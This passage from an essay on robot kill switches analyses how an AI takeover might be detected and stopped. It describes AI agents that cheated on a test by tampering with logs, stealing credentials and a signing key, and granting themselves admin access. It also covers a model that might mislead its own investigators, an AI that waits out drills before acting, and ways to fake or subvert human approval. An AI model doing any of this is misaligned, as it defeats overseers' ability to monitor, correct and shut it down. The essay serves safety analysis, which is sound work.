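Both companies have since changed their rules. Hugging Face now alerts a responder within minutes of a serious signal, any day of the week. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff now have to justify continuing a test, rather than stopping it as they had to on 27 June. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. The equivalent for robots would be the automatic stop, described earlier, that follows a shared alarm.

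OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight in all ten, Axios reported. If people noticed only half of all takeover attempts, and each of the other four steps still had a 90% chance of success, the chance of a successful shutdown would fall from 59% to 33%.

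The July incident also shows how one opponent can interfere with several steps. Some agents tampered with records of their own activity, with partial success. Agents later read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also stole a signing key and used it to make themselves administrators of an internal service. An attacker who stole a kill switch's signing key could forge its orders or permissions.

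These agents were trying to cheat on a test, not seize power. An AI that set out to defeat a shutdown would have more reason than they did to attack the monitoring and the keys. OpenAI concluded that companies need several independent safeguards and should expect attacks on the safeguards themselves.

### Agreeing on who is attacking

RAND tried out the second step with people in four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The 50 participants played the president's senior security advisers. About a third were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not know at first who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled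 AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

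The players identified some measures that made sense no matter who was attacking, such as isolating suspect data centres and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles. This is encouraging for a kill switch, because a country could stop its own robots before it knew who had hijacked them. Agreement on the cause would matter more for a global shutdown order, since rival governments would have to act together.

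Players in all four runs doubted that the United States could carry out a widespread shutdown. They wanted to be able to stop the riskiest machines first, which would require help from manufacturers, including foreign ones. Some thought the switches would have to be physical parts of the machines. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system, so officials would need another trusted way to communicate. Players in every run also wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis.

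They also feared that other states would exploit the chaos. An army that expects an attack is unlikely to switch off its own robots, even if it believes an AI might hijack them.

Four two-hour sessions cannot show how a real government would behave, and the organisers eventually told the players the answer. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had no one to tell them, and when the company disclosed it on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible. Schneier (2026) argues in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Keyholders in rival countries might then have had to vote on a stop order before the model was identified.

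Outsiders also had little information after OpenAI admitted its role. More than a week later, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Researchers from two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated at OpenAI. They had so much text to read that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. Platformer reported that they did not notice it lying but could not rule out that it had misled them. An AI that helped to investigate its own takeover attempt could make the second step fail without anyone noticing.

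### An AI that waits

Even if all five steps worked, an AI could get around the switch by waiting. It could obey every drill until somebody disabled the switch, or until people relied on robots too much to shut them down.

*AI Takeover Failsafes*, a table on a personal website, lists ways to defeat 16 safeguards. One is hardware that stops without regular human approval, much like a robot with an expiring permission. The table suggests that an AI could fake the approval, compromise the people who give it, or use robots to build machines without the switch. Until it managed one of these, though, an AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who approve it.

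Waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers regularly retrain and replace their models. Suppose an attempt would have a 5% chance of success today, because the switch probably works, and a 60% chance in five years. Let d be the chance each year that people catch, retrain or replace the AI. If it cares only about succeeding eventually, waiting is better when

(1 − d)⁵ × 0.60 > 0.05

which is true if d is below about 39%. At 20% a year, waiting gives the AI about a 20% chance of success, four times its chance today. At 50% a year, waiting gives it only about 2%, so it does better to act now, while the switch still works.

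A good switch might therefore only postpone an attempt. But if developers also inspect and replace their models often, the AI has to choose between acting now with a poor chance of success and waiting until its chance is even worse. People would probably prefer a failed early attempt to a successful later one, although even a failed attempt could kill people.

The calculation assumes that an AI loses everything when people replace it, but it might leave something useful for its successors. At OpenAI in July, agents running on a different model found the stolen signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. They could do this whether or not the earlier agents had meant to help.

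Growing dependence on robots is harder to prevent than tampering. As people rely more on robots, a shutdown would do more harm, so keyholders would need more evidence before ordering one. An AI could increase this dependence by being useful, and inspectors would find nothing wrong with the robots.

International competition could speed up the process. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a September 2025 interview, the forecaster and former OpenAI employee describes a scenario in which a race between the United States and China accelerates AI development and could end in a takeover. The race would also give both governments a reason to put robots in their factories quickly and to hesitate before shutting them down.

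### Whether a takeover needs robots

A robot shutdown would not stop an AI that takes power through computers and people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, thinks a takeover could start inside an AI company. She wrote that the incident "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Platformer reported. In her scenario, agents keep hidden access to the company's systems, weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models. The company gives them more and more of its work, while governments and armies come to depend on its AI. By the time such an AI needed robots, it might control the people and software meant to shut them down.

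A hostile AI could also hire people to do physical work. Jack Clark imagines a rogue AI running on stolen computers and paying people to wear sensor gloves, so that it could guide their hands and learn from their movements. He isn't predicting this, but hiring people this way is a cheap substitute for a humanoid robot.

On the other side, the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity. avturchin's forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that an AI could not easily build a robot workforce to replace them, because people would see the construction and attack it before it was finished. If so, taking away an AI's robots would force it either to keep people alive and cooperative or to spend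 years rebuilding in secret.

This is a good argument about human extinction but a weaker one about takeover. An AI can gain lasting power without outliving humanity if it pays, deceives or threatens people so that they keep doing the physical work. But workers can refuse, unlike robots under the AI's control. If enough power station staff found out whom they were working for and walked out, the AI could lose its electricity. Robots therefore seem less important for taking power than for keeping it.

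People disagree about when, or whether, robots could replace those workers. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that within five to ten years AI systems could survive and multiply indefinitely without people. She explains in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that this would require factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to run them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates her there, thinks it may never happen. *AI Takeover Failsafes* estimates that robots will be able to maintain energy and supply chains on their own in 10 to 20 years, after which a blackout would no longer stop the AI.

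### When the switch matters most

Each side may be right at a different time. The table describes three stages, which could overlap or begin at different times in different countries.

| What robots do | What a hostile AI gains from them | How willing people are to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Little essential work | Local violence and sabotage | Very |
| Could run essential industries, but people still can too | Freedom from needing human workers | Fairly, at a high cost |
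| Essential work that people can no longer do | The same, plus people's dependence | Hardly at all |

Today's humanoids are in the first stage, because most of them do not yet do critical work. Stopping them could save lives in an attack but would not decide a takeover. A shutdown could defeat a takeover in the second stage, because the AI would lose its replacement for human workers while people could still manage without robots.

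The third stage favours the sceptics. A mild version is close to the exception that avturchin allows, a world in which every household owns a robot. An AI would not have to build a workforce in secret, because people would already have bought the robots. A switch could still work technically, but the keyholders would have to weigh a possible takeover against the certain loss of food, water or medical care.

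Governments could make the second stage last longer by keeping people trained to do essential work and maintaining equipment that works without robots. Players in all four RAND runs wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. Governments would have to introduce the switch during the first stage, because robots sold without a stop receiver could still be working when the second stage begins.

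A more drastic approach is to stay in the first stage. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, suggested banning robots that can do physical work only humans can do today, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. A ban would not depend on anyone noticing an attack or issuing an order in time. But it would give up most of what people want robots for, and the reader acknowledged that some countries might build them anyway. An AI that needed robots would then need to gain control in only one of those countries.
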